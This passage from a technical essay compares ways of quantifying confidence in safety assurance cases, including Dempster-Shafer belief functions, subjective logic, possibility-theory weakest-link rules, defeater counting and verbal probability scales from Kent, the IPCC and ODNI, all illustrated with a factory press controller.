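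Counting trials works for claims about a single occasion but not for claims that something never happens. After 5,000 trials of the press without a stroke, the formulas give a belief of 0.9996, a sensible value for the claim that the next trial will pass. If one of those trials had produced a stroke, the disbelief would be only 0.0002. That value is still reasonable for the next trial, but the claim that the controller never starts a stroke with the guard open would be false. The engineer has to judge, rather than calculate, how far the trials support a claim of this kind.

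### How uncertainty differs from "undecided"

"Undecided" describes a whole claim, whereas uncertainty is a quantity that can exist alongside belief and disbelief. In the earlier example of two press controllers, one had thousands of successful trials that no independent party had verified, and the other had none. Both claims are undecided because they fail the conditions for strong knowledge. An assessor using opinions might assign (0.9, 0, 0.1) to the first and (0, 0, 1) to the second, which would help a factory owner choose between the controllers. A claim can also be undecided without any uncertainty. For example, a claim with an opinion of (0.5, 0.5, 0) after a thousand mixed results fails the condition that the evidence should point consistently one way.

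The rules of combination differ too. Kleene's tables can make "A or not A" undecided, but its belief in Dempster-Shafer theory is always 1.

Small uncertainties can accumulate into a large one. Suppose the 20 independent premises in the earlier example each have a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The belief that all of them are true is about 0.36, as before, but the disbelief is 0 and the plausibility is 1. A probability of 36% would mean that at least one premise is probably false. The belief function doesn't imply this, because no evidence contradicts any premise. The right description depends on whether the missing 5% comes from known failures or from a lack of evidence, which a single probability doesn't record.

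### Combining two sources with Dempster's rule

Suppose two tools analyse the stopping code and neither finds a fault. The assessor thinks each tool has an 80% chance of being reliable, in which case its result is correct. Otherwise, its result provides no information. For each tool, she therefore assigns a mass of 0.8 to "correct" and 0.2 to "don't know". If the tools' reliabilities are independent, she can multiply the masses for each combination.

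| | Second tool reliable (0.8) | Second tool unreliable (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **First tool reliable (0.8)** | Correct: 0.64 | Correct: 0.16 |
| **First tool unreliable (0.2)** | Correct: 0.16 | Don't know: 0.04 |

The belief that the code is correct is 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.96, leaving 0.04 for "don't know". Dempster's rule gives the same result here as Bloomfield and Rushby's diversity rule, 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

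Now suppose the second tool reports a fault, and the assessor thinks the tool is only 60% likely to be reliable. She then assigns a mass of 0.6 to "faulty" and 0.4 to "don't know".

| | Second tool reliable (0.6) | Second tool unreliable (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **First tool reliable (0.8)** | Impossible: 0.48 | Correct: 0.32 |
| **First tool unreliable (0.2)** | Faulty: 0.12 | Don't know: 0.08 |

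The tools can't both be reliable, because the code can't be both correct and faulty. Dempster's rule removes this conflict of 0.48 and divides the remaining masses by 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, so that they add up to 1 again. Belief is then about 0.62, disbelief 0.23 and "don't know" 0.15.

A mass of 0.8 is therefore read as the chance that a source establishes the claim, which differs from a statement that the claim's probability is at least 0.8. If two experts each said that the code had a probability between 0.8 and 1 of being correct, their agreement alone would not raise the lower limit to 0.96. Combining two masses of 0.8 to get 0.96 also relies on the sources being independent. If both tools use the same faulty component to read the code, they may be unreliable together, and the belief could be as low as 0.8. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that sources are often not independent in practice,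 for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, constructed the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis to which both assign any mass, and the product of their masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, which the rule removes before rescaling what is left to total 1. The combined belief in a tumour is therefore 1, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

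Defenders of the rule reply that the conclusion follows from the inputs. The first doctor has completely ruled out concussion, and the second meningitis. If both exclusions are correct, only the tumour remains. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer when two independent observations have likelihoods in these proportions.

On this view, the mistake is treating the doctors as infallible. Suppose the assessor moves 10% of each doctor's mass to "don't know" to allow for a mistaken examination. Dempster's rule then gives beliefs of about 0.47 for meningitis, 0.47 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour, with 0.05 for "don't know". This is a good reply, but it means the result can depend heavily on a small allowance for error that an assessor might easily omit.

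Ronald Yager's rule instead moves the conflict to "don't know". In Zadeh's example this leaves almost total ignorance, and for the two disagreeing tools it gives 0.32 for belief, 0.12 for disbelief and 0.56 for "don't know". The transferable belief model, a version of the theory, usually keeps the conflict as a separate mass without rescaling the others. Pichon and Denœux (2010) defend this unnormalised rule because it has formal justifications that many rival rules lack. Bloomfield and Rushby see the large number of rules as a sign that researchers haven't settled how to apply the theory.

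Zadeh's result needs at least three possibilities, so it can't occur in quite that form for a claim that is either true or false, but rescaling can still mislead. Suppose one source assigns a mass of 0.99 to a claim and another assigns 0.99 against it, each leaving 0.01 for "don't know". The conflict is about 0.98. After rescaling, belief and disbelief are both about 0.4975, and only 0.005 remains for "don't know". The evidence then looks plentiful and evenly balanced, when one of two sources thought to be excellent is almost certainly wrong. An assessor who reports the conflict of 0.98 alongside the result gives the reader a reason to investigate.

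### Argument types

To use belief functions in an assurance case, an analyst needs rules for each kind of argument step as well as for combining sources that address the same claim. In Ayoub and colleagues' method, the analyst rates how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is, then combines these ratings up the argument tree. For "alternative" arguments, in which each subclaim supports the parent claim by itself, the method uses a standard Dempster-Shafer rule. For "disjoint" arguments, in which each subclaim covers a separate part of the parent claim, it uses a weighted mixture much like Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average. It reduces other cases, such as one subclaim that contains another, to these two.

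Bloomfield and Rushby note that their results for alternative arguments differ greatly from those of Ayoub and colleagues. The treatment of insufficiency may be one reason. Suppose an assessor rates each of two independent pieces of evidence 0.4 sufficient and 0.6 insufficient. If she assigns the 0.6 to the negation of the claim, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.16 / 0.52, or 0.31, which is lower than the 0.4 from either piece alone. If she assigns it to "don't know", the belief is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The second calculation is usually the right one, because evidence that fails to establish a claim isn't evidence against it.

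Cyra and Górski's method treats the steps somewhat differently. It uses Yager's rule for alternative arguments and allows subclaims that cover parts of a parent claim to leave some of it uncovered.

Guiochet and colleagues avoid confusing insufficiency with disbelief by assuming that nothing at the bottom of the tree can be false. Each claim then has a confidence g and an uncertainty of 1 − g. In their example, A is the claim that a system is fit for use, B is the claim that its tests are conclusive, and C is the claim that engineers have formally verified it. B and C each support A, so

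g(A) = p × g(B) + q × g(C) − p × q × g(B) × g(C),

where p is the confidence in A if the assessor has full confidence in B alone, and q is the same for C. With g(B) = 0.5, g(C) = 0.75 and both factors equal to 1, g(A) is 0.875. If p and q are only 0.9, it falls to about 0.82.

Their rule for "complementary" arguments, which need all the subclaims, is less convincing. Here p and q are weights for each subclaim's importance, and confidence in the parent claim can't exceed the average weight. If a press has one serious hazard with weight 1 and one minor hazard with weight 0.2, an assessor who is certain that both are under control gets a confidence of only 0.6. Guiochet and colleagues explain that weights below 1 imply less than full confidence in the inference. Each weight therefore represents both the importance of a subclaim and the strength of the inference, although a hazard can be minor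 without making the inference weak.

### Masses on logical rules

Later work by the same group restored disbelief. *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, a summary from the group's French laboratory, LAAS-CNRS, describes a model with all three quantities, and *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* uses Dempster's rule to develop rules for combining them. In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) write the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions and assign masses to those expressions. They obtain the masses from experts' answers and also offer a version that uses no numbers.

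The simplest step has one premise P and one conclusion C. The analyst places a mass on the rule "if P, then C" and another on the reverse rule "if not P, then not C". Whatever mass she withholds from a rule goes to "don't know". If the premise and the rules are independent, Dempster's rule gives

belief in C = belief in P × mass on "if P, then C",

disbelief in C = disbelief in P × mass on "if not P, then not C".

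Suppose the opinion about P is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the first rule has a mass of 0.9, and the reverse rule has a mass of 0.5. Then the belief in C is 0.72, the disbelief is 0.05, and the remaining 0.23 is uncertainty.

The mass on the reverse rule expresses how necessary the premise is to the conclusion. When the subclaims are false, Hafver and colleagues judge the parent claim false, which corresponds to a mass of 1, while Assurance 2.0 judges it unsupported, which corresponds to a mass of 0. An analyst who places masses on both rules can choose this value separately for each step, such as 1 when the premise is "the press never starts with its guard open" and near 0 when it is "the analysis reports no faults".

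The same approach works for a step with several premises. In the press example, suppose the opinion about subclaim A, on the guard, is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and the opinion about subclaim B, on the stopping code, is (0.8, 0, 0.2). The rule "if A and B, then the press is safe" has a mass of 0.95, which reflects doubt about the list of hazards, and each reverse rule has a mass of 1. The belief that the press is safe is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The disbelief is 0.05, all of it from the guard, and the uncertainty is about 0.27. If further analysis removed all doubt about the stopping code, the belief would rise to about 0.86, but the disbelief would stay at 0.05, so the engineers would also have to look into the evidence against the guard.

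These calculations need more than a single probability for each claim. Herd and colleagues note that Idmessaoud and colleagues ask about the step to the conclusion from each premise separately and from the premises together, which adds to the work.

### Opinions across a whole argument

Duan and colleagues apply Jøsang's opinions to the whole argument and represent them with beta distributions. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from fortiss, describes a tool that uses their approach to compute opinions from defeaters. In its example, engineers have ruled out 15 of the 29 defeaters that bear on the top claim. The formulas count only evidence for and against a claim, so the assessor has to decide how to treat the other 14, which nobody has investigated. Counting them as evidence against the claim would give an opinion of about (0.48, 0.45, 0.06), which turns open questions into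 disbelief. Leaving them out would give (0.88, 0, 0.12), which is very favourable for a claim with 14 unanswered objections.

Subjective logic also pools evidence differently from Dempster's rule. Its cumulative fusion, meant for independent sources, adds up the observations behind each opinion. An opinion of (0.8, 0, 0.2) is equivalent to eight favourable observations, since 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. Two such opinions make 16 observations and a belief of 16/18, or 0.89, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.96. Pooling observations is appropriate for estimating a rate, and Dempster's rule is appropriate when either source could establish the claim by itself. (For the two tools that disagreed, the methods give identical results.)

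Herd and colleagues extend this approach by assigning an opinion to every part of an argument and an operator to every step. Their top claim requires two subclaims. The first rests on one piece of evidence, and the second on either of two safety measures. They assume that each step adds some uncertainty, so they give it the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05) when its premises are true.

| Part of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
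|---|---|---|---|
| First subclaim | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| One safety measure | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| The alternative measure | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Second subclaim (either measure is enough) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Top claim | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The considerable disbelief in the alternative measure hardly affects the top claim, because the other measure would be enough. When Herd and colleagues assumed perfect evidence, belief in the top claim was still only 0.86, and the shortfall came entirely from the reasoning steps. An engineer with these results would gain more from strengthening the reasoning than from repeating tests she already trusts.

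The operator for "and" partly undermines the separation of belief from ignorance. Multiplying the beliefs in the two subclaims gives 0.82 × 0.85, or about 0.70, but the operator gives about 0.78 before the final step. The operator converts some uncertainty into belief so that the expected probability of the conjunction equals the product of the separate expected probabilities. The extra 0.08 comes from the base rates of 0.5, not from evidence. Disbelief and uncertainty are also easy to confuse in words. In one comparison, Herd and colleagues label an opinion of (0, 1, 0) "full uncertainty", although it is total disbelief.

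### Soundness, counter-evidence and strength in one calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby object that these methods are meant to assess three things at once: whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives counter-evidence, and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, no disbelief should remain by the time assessors estimate confidence, so they need only ordinary probability. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that belief functions are plausible for weighing evidence against a claim, but think these functions poorly represent the logical reasoning above it.

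The disagreement between the two tools supports Bloomfield and Rushby's objection. A belief of 0.62 that the stopping code is correct is a poor basis for a decision when an engineer could check whether the reported fault is real. Strong enough favourable evidence could even outweigh a real fault. Combining soundness with strength causes a similar problem. A certain premise with a mass of 0.7 on the rule gives the same belief in the conclusion as a premise with a belief of 0.7 and a certain rule. In the first argument the step may be invalid, and they would send it back for repair, whereas in the second the step is sound and the evidence needs attention.

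The criticism that belief functions represent logic poorly seems too strong for the version that assigns masses to logical rules. If every rule is certain and the premises are independent, the belief in a conclusion that needs all the premises is the product of the beliefs in them. Bloomfield and Rushby used the same product rule in 2022, and both approaches have the drawback that the result falls as the argument grows.

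A combined calculation can also be useful while the assessment is unfinished, because the opinions can help engineers decide which defeaters to work on first. A claim with high uncertainty needs more evidence, and one with high disbelief may need a change to the design. Herd and colleagues propose recalculating the opinions after each round of development of an AI system. Nešić et al. (2021) compare the idea behind such calculations to an assessor's review, in which she either accepts a claim or asks for more information. The method is better suited to requesting information than to accepting claims, because it can show where the evidence is missing or contradictory but can't resolve the contradiction.

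## Combining ordered words without numbers

Belief functions require more numbers from an assessor than probability does, although she may have started with only a word. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* argues that the numbers in such methods are often a naive encoding of experts' qualitative judgements. An alternative is to keep the words and use only their order. Suppose an assessor grades every claim "possible", "likely" or "near-certain", from weakest to strongest. She knows that "near-certain" is stronger than "likely" but not by how much, so she can compare grades but can't add or multiply them.

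### The weakest-link rule

If a parent claim needs all its subclaims, the simplest rule gives it the lowest grade among them. Suppose, in the press example, it is near-certain that the controller never starts a stroke with the guard open, near-certain that the list of hazards is complete, but only likely that the controller always stops the stroke when the operator releases the button. The claim that the press is safe is then graded likely. Only better evidence about stopping can raise that grade, so the engineers can see where to work. The rule extends Kleene's table for "and", which takes the lower of two values, to any number of grades.

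Possibility theory provides a formal basis for the rule. An assessor who uses it ranks the situations that might obtain by how surprising each would be. The possibility of a claim, written Π, depends on the least surprising situation in which the claim is true. Its necessity, written N, depends on the least surprising situation in which it is false: the more surprising that situation, the more necessary the claim. On a numerical scale from 0 to 1,

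N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

When the grades are words, the assessor reverses their order instead of subtracting. A claim is near-certain if she would be very surprised to find it false, likely if she would be mildly surprised, and merely possible if she would not be surprised either way.

In the press example, she would be mildly surprised by a failure to stop and very surprised by a stroke with the guard open or a missing hazard. The least surprising way for the three claims not to be true together is a failure to stop, so their conjunction is likely. In general,

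N(A ∧ B) = min(N(A), N(B)).

In probability theory, each extra way of failing can add to the doubt, but in possibility theory only the least surprising one counts.

### Twenty likely premises

Under the weakest-link rule, likely premises support a likely conclusion, whether there are 20 of them or 2,000. This does not hold for probabilities in general. In the earlier example, 20 independent premises at 95% had only about a 36% chance of all being true. The probability that several claims are all true can be no higher than the lowest of their separate probabilities (the upper Fréchet bound), and it is that high only if the other claims are all true whenever the weakest one is. An assessor who reads the grades as probabilities and applies the rule is therefore making the most optimistic assumption possible.

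Possibility theory avoids the contradiction because it calls a claim likely only if every situation in which the claim is false would be at least somewhat surprising. In the batch of 20 guard sensors, exactly one is defective, so each has a 95% chance of being good. But the engineer has no reason to find a defect in one sensor more surprising than in another, so a defect in sensor 1 would not be surprising at all. The necessity of "sensor 1 is good" is therefore zero, and she can't call the claim likely. If she could call it likely for each of the 20 sensors, she would also have to call it likely that the whole batch was good, which she knows to be false.

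An engineer can therefore use the rule safely if "likely" marks claims she is prepared to treat as true together, but not if it is shorthand for 95%. Someone who writes a long safety case and would sign every claim in it, but expects to have made a mistake somewhere, is using the word in the second way.

The rule also ignores how many premises have the lowest grade. A case with one likely premise and 19 near-certain ones gets the same result as a case with 20 likely premises. Engineers who start with 20 likely premises and raise 19 of them to near-certain will therefore see no change in the top claim's grade until they raise the last one. Reporting the number of premises at the lowest grade alongside the grade itself would distinguish these cases without arithmetic on the ranks.

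### Two likely sources for one claim

When two sources each support a claim on their own, the corresponding rule gives the claim the better of their grades. A claim supported only by sources graded "likely" therefore stays "likely", no matter how many there are or how independent they are. But when two independent analysis tools each had an 80% chance of establishing that the stopping code was correct, the chance that at least one did so was 96%.

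*Pertinent Information retrieval based on Possibilistic Bayesian network* (2012) distinguishes two versions of possibility theory, whose rules for combining uncertainties explain the difference. Both use the formula

Π(A ∧ B) = Π(A | B) * Π(B),

but the star stands for multiplication in the quantitative version and for the minimum in the qualitative one. Let A and B be the claims that the first and second tools are unreliable, each with a possibility of 0.2 whether or not the other is true. Multiplication gives a possibility of 0.04 that both are unreliable, and thus a necessity of 0.96 that at least one is reliable. The minimum gives 0.2 and 0.8. In the qualitative version, two failures together are no more surprising than one. The quantitative version can represent agreement between sources, but it needs a numerical scale.

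The order of the words can't justify repairing the qualitative version with a rule that two independent likely sources make a claim near-certain. Suppose "near-certain" means at least 95%. Two sources are enough if each has an 80% chance of establishing the claim. With a 60% chance each, two give only 84% and it takes four to pass 95%, although "likely" ranks below "near-certain" in both cases.

Even without numbers, one can show that a second source raises confidence in a claim. In *Algebraic Approach for Confidence Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Yamagata and Matsuno use a partial order, in which some levels of confidence are higher than others and some can't be compared. Roughly, an argument that depends on more things being true deserves less confidence. If two arguments independently support the same claim, only what they have in common needs to hold, so confidence in the claim is higher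 than either argument alone would justify. They prove this under a few conditions, the most important being that neither argument's evidence includes all of the other's. They also show that probability is a special case of their system.

Yamagata and Matsuno apply the result to an argument that a computer simulation correctly reproduces how cells cluster during the formation of lymphoid tissue. One line of argument rests only on experts' inspection of snapshots from the simulation, and another combines such inspection with calibration results. If the experts' opinion is the same in both, the first line adds no evidence and may not increase confidence. They recommend describing the experts' opinions explicitly so that a reader can tell them apart.

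The condition is weak because two arguments could share nearly all their evidence and still satisfy it. A partial order can show that confidence has increased, but not whether the increase is large enough to matter, so an assessor can't use it to decide when to replace "likely" with "near-certain".

### Qualitative capacities

Necessity also doesn't let an assessor record strong evidence for a claim alongside slight evidence against it, because if a claim has any necessity at all, its negation has none. Belief functions can record both. Idmessaoud and colleagues use qualitative capacities to build an alternative to their numerical method that can do the same, and they adapt the rules of combination and the questions put to experts.

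A capacity grades every set of possibilities, and a set never has a lower grade than any set it contains. The calculation is similar to the one for belief functions, but it takes the highest grade instead of a sum. In the signal light example, an assessor might have moderate support for "green" and strong support for "yellow or green". The grade for "yellow or green" is then "strong", the higher of the two.

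The numerical method combines a premise P with a rule by multiplying their masses, and the qualitative method takes the lower of their grades. The following table applies both methods to a step from P to a conclusion C. From lowest to highest, the grades are "none", "slight", "moderate", "strong", "very strong" and "complete". The numbers come from the earlier example of such a step, and the words are one reasonable way to grade them.

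| | Grade | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in P | Strong | 0.8 |
| Disbelief in P | Slight | 0.1 |
| Support for "if P, then C" | Very strong | 0.9 |
| Support for "if not P, then not C" | Moderate | 0.5 |
| Belief in C | Strong | 0.72 |
| Disbelief in C | Slight | 0.05 |
| Belief after five such steps in a row | Strong | 0.47 |
| Disbelief after five such steps in a row | Slight | 0.003 |

After one step, the two methods agree fairly well. After five steps, the grades are unchanged, while the numerical belief has fallen below one half and the disbelief almost to zero. The grades describe the argument better if the doubts about the five rules all come from one questionable assumption about the operating conditions, because the numerical method then counts the same doubt five times. If each rule could fail for its own reasons, the numerical result is better, because the grades don't show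 how fragile the chain has become.

The numerical method calculates ignorance by subtraction. Grades can't be subtracted, so an assessor has to judge ignorance from the grades for belief and disbelief. If both are slight, this suggests that evidence is missing, while two strong grades suggest a conflict that someone should investigate.

Qualitative and quantitative assessments can also be used together. In *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024) collect both kinds of judgement from experts at the same time and use them to assess an argument about the robustness of machine-learning models. They intend the assessment for early in a project, when the product owner has only a template for the assurance case and must choose among technical approaches of differing maturity. A ranking may be enough for that choice, even if not for approval.

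*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) develops a mixed method called Certus, in which an engineer can write that she has "very high belief" in a claim. Each phrase represents a fuzzy set, a set to which values can belong by degrees, defined over the claim's possibility and necessity. The engineer also specifies how belief passes up the argument. One option is to take the minimum, the weakest-link rule, and a reader can see which steps rely on it.

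### Averages of ranks

Some methods number the grades and average them. One by Yamamoto, included in Graydon and Holloway's survey, scores claims from −2 to 2 and combines the scores by a weighted average. "Satisfied" and "unsatisfied" have opposite scores, so with equal weights they average to 0, the score for "unknown".

Averaging could be a dangerous mistake for the factory press. If the controller reliably stops the stroke but is known to start one with the guard open, the average is "unknown". A press that nobody has examined gets the same score, although it needs an examination and the first press is already known to be unsafe and needs a repair. With more subclaims, the failure is even harder to see. Nine subclaims at 2 and one at −2 average 1.6, close to the best possible score, whereas the weakest-link rule would give −2.

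Graydon and Holloway describe a similar calculation in a method by Denney, Pai and Habli, which grades confidence on five levels from "very low" to "very high". In one example, confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof. If the levels are scored from 1 to 5 and the weights are equal, "very low" for the specification and "very high" for the proof average to "medium". But if the specification is probably wrong, a proof that the software meets it is little reason to think the software is right.

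Averages are also unreliable for comparing cases, because the distances between the scores are arbitrary. Suppose one case has two subclaims graded "high" and another has one graded "very high" and one graded "medium". With scores of 1 to 5, both average 4. If "very high" scores 6 instead of 5, the second case averages 4.5 and the first still averages 4. If "high" scores 4.5 instead of 4, the averages are reversed. All three sets of scores keep the words in the same order, so the order is no basis for choosing between them. The weakest-link rule ranks the first case higher under all three, because its lowest grade is "high" and the second case's is "medium".

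### Counting eliminated defeaters

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, count reasons for doubt instead of grading support. They use eliminative induction, which they trace to Francis Bacon and which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed. In this approach, confidence in a hypothesis grows as investigators find reasons to doubt it and rule them out. If an assessor has identified n of these reasons, called defeaters, and eliminated i of them, the claim has a Baconian probability of i/n.

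Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a program with four basic blocks, which are stretches of code with one entrance and one exit. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that makes every execution of the faulty statement fail. There are four defeaters, one for each block. One successful test that runs through three of the blocks eliminates three defeaters, so the grade rises from 0/4 to 3/4. They warn against reading this as 75%. The grade means that one block remains unexamined, and repeating the same test would eliminate no more defeaters.

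These four are rebutting defeaters, which would make the claim false. Undermining defeaters are doubts about the evidence: the test oracle may be wrong, the results may belong to another version, or the record of which blocks ran may be incorrect. Undercutting defeaters are doubts about the inference. For example, the engineers may have overlooked a block.

The kinds of defeater matter because some eliminations depend on others. If the assessor has eliminated three of the four rebutting defeaters and two of the three undermining ones, with the oracle still in doubt, adding the counts gives 5/7. She would also get 5/7 if she had fully verified the test evidence but the test had covered only two blocks. In the second case she knows that two blocks are free of egregious errors, but in the first she can't be sure of any block because the oracle is in doubt.

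Goodenough and colleagues don't allow reducing 2/4 to 1/2 or writing it as 0.5, because 2/4 means that two doubts remain and 1/2 means that one does. For the same reason, 3/5 and 6/10 are different grades, but the notation doesn't show which is better. The case with 3/5 has fewer open doubts, but they might be more serious. For example, its two doubts might be that the press starts with its guard open in cold weather and that the operator's button can stick, while the four in the other case concern missing signatures on test records. The more serious doubts could just as easily be in the 6/10 case. The grades might even differ only because of wording, since an assessor who splits each of five doubts into two turns 3/5 into 6/10 without learning anything.

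Assessors can compare some cases without judging how serious each defeater is. If two teams work from the same ten defeaters, and the second has eliminated all those the first has plus one more, the second has made more progress. This is a partial order, like the one Yamagata and Matsuno use, and it leaves most pairs of cases unranked. To compare the rest, assessors could grade each open defeater by seriousness and compare the most serious one in each case, which applies the weakest-link rule to doubts.

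The assessor also has to decide when a defeater counts as eliminated. An egregious error appears the first time its block runs, but Goodenough and colleagues note that other errors appear only in some executions. Similarly, a fault that starts the press on one attempt in 100,000 would have about a 95% chance of not appearing in any of the 5,000 trials. Whether the trials eliminate the defeater "the press starts with its guard open" therefore depends on how rare a fault the assessor is willing to ignore.

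A full score depends on how hard the assessor looked for objections. Goodenough and colleagues allow a speaker who has rejected every rebuttal she can identify to drop Toulmin's qualifier or replace it with "certainly", although they accept that no list of defeaters is ever complete. A hasty reviewer who thinks of two objections and answers both can reach 2/2, while a careful one who has answered five and then discovers a sixth falls from 5/5 to 5/6, even though she now knows more about the system.

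## Turning words into numbers and numbers into words

Qualifiers ranked by strength can show which claim in an assurance case is weakest, but not whether 20 "likely" claims are together good enough to act on. Judging that requires deciding how probable "likely" is. American intelligence officers faced this problem in the 1950s, and much of the work on verbal probability scales goes back to their attempts to solve it.

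### A serious possibility and a fair chance

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked what odds the estimators had in mind. Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he gave his own estimate as about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The phrase was so vague that they had agreed on it without noticing that their estimates differed.

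Ten years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They concluded it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), the officer who wrote the report later said he had meant this as a warning, in the sense that a C is a "fair" grade, and that the odds were about three in ten. The secretary of defense remembered reading it that way. But the commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Joint Chiefs had endorsed it. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed. About 60 years later the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop what "fair chance" meant. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports answers from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

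A percentage would have removed only part of the confusion. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* notes that the Joint Chiefs had assessed a landing near the port of Trinidad, not at the Bay of Pigs. They also wrote that ultimate success would depend on a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that their opinion of the invasion force came from second- and third-hand reports. If they had written "30%", officials could still have applied the figure to the wrong plan, ignored the condition or forgotten how weak the evidence was.

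### Three scales

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify or a reader could follow. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and settled on five bands.

Two later scales are in wide use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has used the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). American intelligence analysts must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

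| Kent | IPCC | ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% |
| | Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
| | Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
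| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% |

A claim with a probability of 85% is "probable" for Kent, "likely" for the IPCC and "very likely" for ODNI. The IPCC's bands overlap, so any claim that is very likely is also likely, and "likely" sets only a minimum. ODNI's "likely" also has a maximum, which is 80%. If a safety engineer calls a claim "likely" without saying which scale she means, the reader can't tell whether she has ruled out a probability of 95%.

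A scale also has to suit the people who write with it. A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that ODNI's seven bands are too many and that four would do. He says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he has written and edited used the official framework. This is one person's experience, but Kent met the same resistance. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought he was giving language a false precision. He admitted they were right that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

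### Likelihood and confidence as separate grades

The IPCC uses a second scale, running from "very low" to "very high" confidence, to grade the quality of the knowledge behind a finding. *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a summary by the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), explains that the grade depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Confidence in this sense is close to strength of knowledge and is not a probability.

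ODNI makes a similar distinction and forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An engineer who followed this rule for the factory press might write: "The press is very unlikely to start with its guard open. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have seen only a summary of the trials." If she wrote "We have low confidence that the press is very unlikely to start", a reader could take her to mean that the press probably does start.

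Kent noticed a related problem with phrases such as "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them gives about 56%, although the writer almost certainly meant 75%. He wanted readers to take the odds from "likely" and ignore "we believe". Multiplying is also questionable because it treats the event as impossible if the belief is wrong, the same problem as with a doubtful sideclaim.

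Separate scales work only if writers can tell them apart. The National Intelligence University found that agencies had struggled to apply ODNI's directive because it doesn't define the confidence levels. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, found that authors increasingly used confidence terms, while the distinctions between the IPCC's uncertainty scales remained unclear. When an author writes "high confidence" where she could have estimated a probability, the reader has no figure for the risk.

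### Why "possible" has no band

"Possible" appears on none of the three scales. For Kent it means only that something is neither certain nor impossible. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important matters whose odds they could not estimate, and never to add a modifier to it. At a racetrack, he wrote, any of ten horses could possibly win, even one with three legs. Calling that win possible doesn't convey the overwhelming odds against it.

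People nevertheless use "possible" as if it belonged on the scale. Kent described a second meaning in ordinary speech, a fairly low probability, below 40%, 30% or 20%. Photo-interpreters used the word in a third sense, calling a building's function "possible" when it was more likely than the alternatives they had considered, which was roughly what Kent meant by "probable". In the Cipher Brief's proposal for four bands, "possible" covers 30% to 50%.

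If "possible" excludes only impossibility, it covers probabilities from just above 0% to just below 100%. Neither "possible" nor "undecided" should be converted to a probability of 50%.

In an assurance case, "It is possible that the press starts in the cold" works best as a defeater. Engineers can investigate this possibility, but should not enter a number for it in a calculation until they have evidence about how the press behaves in the cold.

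### How readers interpret the words

An early CIA survey asked analysts and policy officers what odds they attached to common expressions. For "probably", the most frequent answer was 75% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, and 90% of the analysts and 86% of the policy officers gave answers close enough to count as agreement. They agreed less about "highly likely", which most often meant 90% to analysts and 80% to policy officers. For "may", the analysts' most frequent answer was 50%, and 73% of them agreed. Respondents also disagreed about "the next few years", which meant two to three years to 19% of them, two to four to 30%, and two to five to 34%.

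The survey suggests that people who work together can share a fairly stable meaning for a common word such as "probably". Their answers varied less than those Kent found for "serious possibility", perhaps because people have less experience with an unusual phrase. Readers outside the profession are less likely to share that meaning.

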